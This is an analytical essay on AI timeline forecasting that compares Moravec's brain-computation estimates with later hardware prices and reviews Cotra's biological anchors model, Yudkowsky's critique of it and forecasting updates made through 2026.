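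In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky dates the first supercomputer with 10^13 ops/s to 2008, which is six years too late, and credits Moravec with having nearly "nailed" it. He may have been thinking of Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos that was the first to reach 10^15 ops/s, a hundred times the target, according to TOP500's *June 2008* (2008).

Supercomputers also passed Moravec's later estimate of 10^14 ahead of schedule. In 1998 he expected them to reach it within a decade, and TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) lists IBM's BlueGene/L at 1.37 × 10^14. He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes. Roadrunner had nearly that much, 98 terabytes, and cost $100 million, according to Oil IT's *TOP500—Department of Energy's 'Roadrunner' breaks petaflop*.

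### When $1,000 was enough

The date for a $1,000 computer depends on what counts as an operation. Graphics cards are now the cheapest source of arithmetic. They do thousands of calculations at once, and can do more per second if the numbers are less precise. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three, but neural networks usually work well with 16-bit numbers.

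*Mind Children* forecast that a $1,000 computer would reach 10^13 ops/s in 2030. Counting 32-bit operations, computers in that price range met the target in March 2017. Smith (2017), in *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce GTX 1080 Ti*, gives the graphics card's speed as 1.13 × 10^13 ops/s and its price as $699. The rest of the computer costs extra, but $1,000 in 1988 was worth about $2,000 by 2017, which would cover it.

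For the 1998 target of 10^14 operations per second, whether $1,000 buys enough computing power depends on numerical precision. At 16 bits, it did by 2020 at the latest, when Nvidia launched the RTX 3080 at $699 with a stated peak of 1.19 × 10^14. At 32 bits, $1,000 has never been enough. The RTX 5080, which Nvidia priced at $999 in January 2025, does 5.6 × 10^13, just over half the target. At 4 bits, the same card does 9 × 10^14, nine times the target.

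| Target | Moravec's date | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 ops/s for $10 million | before 2010 | 2003 |
| 10^14 ops/s in a supercomputer | by about 2008 | by June 2005 |
| 10^13 ops/s for $1,000 | by 2030 | 2017, at 32 bits |
| 10^14 ops/s for $1,000 | before 2030 | by 2020 at 16 bits; not yet at 32 |

Moravec's writings support either choice. His example of an instruction was adding two 10-digit numbers, which takes slightly more than 32 bits. But he also thought that a synapse stores about one byte, or 8 bits, and demanding much more precision than that from a machine doing the brain's work would be odd. The 16-bit date seems fairer, though it is still generous, because Nvidia's figures are theoretical peaks and Moravec rated computers by how fast they ran benchmark programs.

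The $1,000 computer still has far less memory than Moravec estimated for the brain. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of his figure and only 5 gigabytes more than the GTX 1080 Ti had eight years earlier.

Premise 3, the steady fall in the price of computing, held up overall, though not in the way Moravec expected. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, looked at 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that operations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Moravec had reported a doubling every year. At the slower pace, the millionfold improvement he needed from 1997 would have taken until the late 2040s. But the improvement from a 100-MIPS personal computer in 1997 to the RTX 3080 in 2020 works out to one doubling every 14 months. Most of the difference comes from moving the work from general-purpose processors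 to graphics chips, and then using numbers with fewer bits.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the 1998 paper, suggested that specialised chips might match the brain's computing power sooner. Moravec agreed that such chips sometimes help and mentioned graphics hardware, but he thought the advantage might be "fleeting".

Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of chips in AI data centres grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. By the end of that period, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 ops/s at 16 bits, which is very close to Moravec's estimate for the brain. The trend has since reversed for home buyers. Stockton (2026), in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*, reported that the $999 card had doubled in price by late October, and TechSpot reported in *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months.

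### What the machines can do

Moravec also forecast the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. He pictured their progress as a rising flood that would cover theorem proving and chess first, because they lie well below locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

Moravec was right about theorem proving. His example in 1998 was EQP, a program that took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer to prove an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. By December 2026, an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

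Vision is still a relative weakness of AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Moravec would have predicted this pattern, although scores this high suggest that models have already come far in the skills he expected machines to master late.

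Moravec was wrong to rank social interaction as harder for computers than proving theorems, at least for the part that consists of talking. Language models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could settle famous conjectures.

Moravec's forecast of four generations of robots fared worse. He expected reasoning to come last, but machines learned to reason without bodies. Small robot vacuum cleaners did find a mass market, as he hoped. But the universal robot he expected to follow them by 2010, or by 2020 in the later *Robots* slides, is still not an ordinary household product. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the delay well, because he thought 5,000 MIPS would be enough for that robot and 5 million for one as capable as a monkey, and the $699 card of 2017 does 11 million.

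In the Scientific American article, Moravec wrote that if computing power does not eventually lead to human-level abilities, robots will still lack "specific animal or human skills" even after their computers can match the whole brain. Household dexterity is the obvious candidate for such a skill so far. Brains may have some ability that computers lack, which is the explanation Moravec had in mind. But his figures for animals may instead be too low, or robots may have too few examples to learn from, since nobody had a collection of recorded movements comparable to the world's text. The last explanation is Hanson's knowledge objection.

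### How well the timing fits

The timing appears to fit premise 4. Brain-equivalent hardware became cheap around 2020, and within six years AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI is not yet human-level in the full sense. When Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). But Moravec allowed ten to twenty years between cheap hardware and thinking machines, so his forecast for 2040 could still come true.

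But nobody built these models on $1,000 computers. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At 16-bit precision, those chips can perform roughly 5 × 10^21 operations per second, equal to about 50 million brains by Moravec's estimate.

David Villa, another commentator, asked in 1998 why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a human-level machine, if only to prove that it was possible. Moravec answered that it would take at least hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off. He preferred to wait, because time increases computing power exponentially, while money brings "merely linear" increases. But a budget a million times larger buys as much computing power as waiting through twenty doublings, which would take fifty years at the pace graphics chips have improved.

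A brain's worth of computing became cheap at about the same time as companies began buying millions of brains' worth. The dates alone can't show which change mattered more. They fit Moravec's broader claim that a lack of computing power held AI back, since the field advanced quickly once it had plenty. They give much less support to the idea that 10^14 ops/s was the amount AI needed.

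## From the cost of running a brain to the cost of training a model

Moravec's brain-equivalent hardware would still need software, and in modern machine learning, producing the software takes far more computing than running it. Developers start with a neural network whose numbers, called parameters, are set at random, then adjust them little by little over billions of examples until the network performs well. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute.

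OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, processed 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) during training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated that a person would need about 100 billion seconds, or over 3,000 years, to read that much. Training GPT-3 therefore took at least 100 billion times as much computing as running it for one second at human reading speed.

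Moravec had little reason in 1988 to count the computing power needed for training. As Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, people at that time wrote a chess program and then ran it, and they could train neural networks only about three layers deep. A huge separate training phase seemed necessary only after deep learning became dominant. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected intelligent machines to learn a great deal, but to do so while thinking, much as Moravec's second generation of robots would learn on the job.

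### A lifetime of computing

The simplest fix is to count the computing a brain does while it grows up. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach full productivity. At Moravec's 10^14 ops/s, that comes to 10^23 operations. OpenAI used about the same amount to train GPT-3, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten reviewing Cotra's forecast. GPT-3 was far below human level, so this much computing was not enough with the methods of 2020. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 operations, only ten times more.

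Cotra thought that even 10^24 was much too low. Neural networks need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies also start with abilities that evolution gave them, such as a readiness to recognise faces, which a network may have to learn. Human technology also usually compares worse with nature in the resources needed to make it than in those needed to run it.

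AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. Cotra also argued that if ten or a hundred times as much were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. She raised the lifetime estimate a thousandfold to allow for the inefficiency of machine learning, and then to about 10^28 operations because nobody had succeeded with less. She still gave the lifetime estimate only a 5% chance of being the right guide.

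### Cotra's model

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, which, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the training compute this would take using the methods of 2020:

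1. The brain does about 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure she took from Carlsmith's work. Since human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, she assumed that the model would need ten times as much, or 10^16.
2. Neural networks of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
3. A network with more parameters needs more training examples. Cotra took the relationship from existing networks, where the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.
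4. Each example lasts for some length of time, which she called the effective horizon. It is roughly how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

Training compute is the operations per second, times the seconds per example (the horizon), times the number of examples. The horizon was Cotra's biggest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at every word, but one that has to master new skills over several months might practise for months before anyone can judge the result. She therefore split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

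These gave her three "anchors". She added three more, based on a human lifetime, the genome and all of evolution, and assigned a 10% probability to none of the six being enough.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
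| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, weeks to decades per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than any anchor allows | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10^4 FLOP/s. She multiplied the total by 10^16 seconds of evolution.

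The second half of the model projects how much computing people can afford. In Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would jump until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends make effective compute (the amount of computing, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it) grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

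Like Moravec, Cotra started from the brain's computing power and looked for the year when falling prices would make the necessary hardware affordable. But Moravec's threshold was a $1,000 computer, while Cotra allowed for training runs costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Instead of assuming, as he did, that software would soon follow hardware, she estimated the computing needed to produce the software, though she still assumed that developers would have suitable data.

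The brain estimate matters more in Cotra's model than in Moravec's, because a bigger network needs more training examples as well as more operations per second. By her account, a tenfold change in the network's operations per second changes the training compute about a hundredfold. On her trends, using Moravec's 10^14 instead of Carlsmith's 10^15 would therefore make the forecast date about five years earlier. The horizon matters far more, because going from the short one to the long one multiplies the training compute by ten million.

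### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing it takes to build one with a given amount of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they don't know the other two, and not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast.

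Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to be meaningful, and he argued that the same is true of computation. He wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", and thought people find the comparison of computing power more convincing only because they know less about how brains and future AI systems compute.

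Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky didn't think a steady halving of the computing power required could represent it. If algorithms had improved at her rate, someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match professional Go players with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train deep networks. He expected AI developers to find a different method that needed less computing power, rather than make the one Cotra described more efficient.

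Yudkowsky also thought her dates were too late, which seems to conflict with his claim that the calculation gives almost no information about timing. His imaginary opponents raise this objection in the dialogue, and he concedes that they have a point. He replies that the method is uninformative, but that his own view of AI, which he reached by other means, implied a median well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had not assumed that developers would use the methods of 2020. She had estimated how much computation one brute-force route would need. If someone finds a route that needs less, AI will arrive sooner, so her date is a rough upper limit. This answers the complaint that she ignored new methods, but it assumes that the brute-force route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Karnofsky also said that he would take a forecast based on watts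 seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had begun to match insects when it used about as much power as an insect. He thought AI had that kind of record with computation.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, defended the emphasis on computing power. He wrote that computing power had grown by many factors of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should use computing power, labour and time, but give the most attention to computing power because it had changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3.

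Paul Christiano's figures from chess suggest that both were partly right. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, whereas modern hardware cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, suggested that this is because each algorithm improves with more computing only up to a point, and new algorithms let the improvement continue. If he is right, computing power can track progress well for decades, but only while researchers keep finding new algorithms.

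### Six years later

Alexander's review found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra's assumptions implied. Over six years, that is a factor of about 1.5 million instead of 2,200. Cotra had come close on spending and on the price of computing. She had left out the fact that companies would run their training for longer, but her main error was about algorithms. They became about three times more efficient each year, and she had assumed about 1.3 times. (Raw computing also happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, so with her rate of algorithmic progress the total would have been 4.7.)

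Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she expected progress on a transformative task to be slower than on a narrow benchmark. Even halving every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low an estimate of progress. Alexander attributes this to the 2012 classifier being easy to match, with few improvements left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had many to find.

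In a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the forecast by about 18 years. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 takes about 29 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, which gives 2049, and 11 years at 10.7-fold, which gives 2031. Alexander reports a date close to 2031 from a fuller model. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's work to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the date became 2030.

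Some readers spotted the problem in less than six years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and little on the trends. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reran her model with different inputs and got a median of 2030 or earlier for human-level AI. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn had only two more years of data than Cotra. He also criticised her for giving the trends in price and algorithms single values instead of ranges, which made early dates look less likely than they should have.

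The review's favourable verdict on the rest of the model is open to dispute. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters believed in early 2026, but agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than the predicted event happening. Alexander also points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so using the medium horizon alone barely changes the result. Critics answer that this does not support the method, since two bad estimates can cancel by luck.

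David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a subtler problem. Cotra had judged how far machine learning fell short of the brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet her model treats the result as the requirement for 2020 and lowers it as algorithms improve from then on. If algorithms improve threefold a year, setting the starting date five years too early or too late changes the requirement by a factor of about 240. At the measured growth rate, this moves the forecast date by a little over two years.

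### Forecasts without the brain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, still uses effective compute but no longer bases the amount required on biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases it on the length of the coding tasks current AI systems can complete, how much they speed up programmers, and how much revenue they earn.

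These forecasts shortened quickly during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the whole team thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They defined this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

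Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid 2027 and mid 2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

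Yudkowsky's warning about knowledge has held up. Cotra modelled hardware prices and spending well, but her median still looks about twenty years too late because she misjudged how fast algorithms would improve. Yudkowsky was also right that the forecast would err on the late side. His advice not to expect good information about timing until about two years beforehand looks reasonable, given how much a specialist team changed its forecast in three months.

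He was less successful in predicting what would replace Cotra's route. He suspected that GPT-style networks would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, and he expected a new paradigm if human-level AI took until 2040. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, and all the leading systems are still based on deep learning. Test-time compute, which lets a model do more computing while it works on an answer, is arguably the kind of change he had in mind, because it improved AI without a matching increase in training. Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, it was added to large trained networks and did not replace them.

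Yudkowsky's broadest claim, that matching a machine's resources to a brain's gives no information about dates, is harder to judge. Once the growth rates are corrected, assuming a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours gives a date close to current forecasts. But the anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, and if computing grows 10.7-fold a year, that range spans nearly thirteen years, from about 2025 to 2037. With growth that fast, almost any anchor in the table would have looked fairly good.
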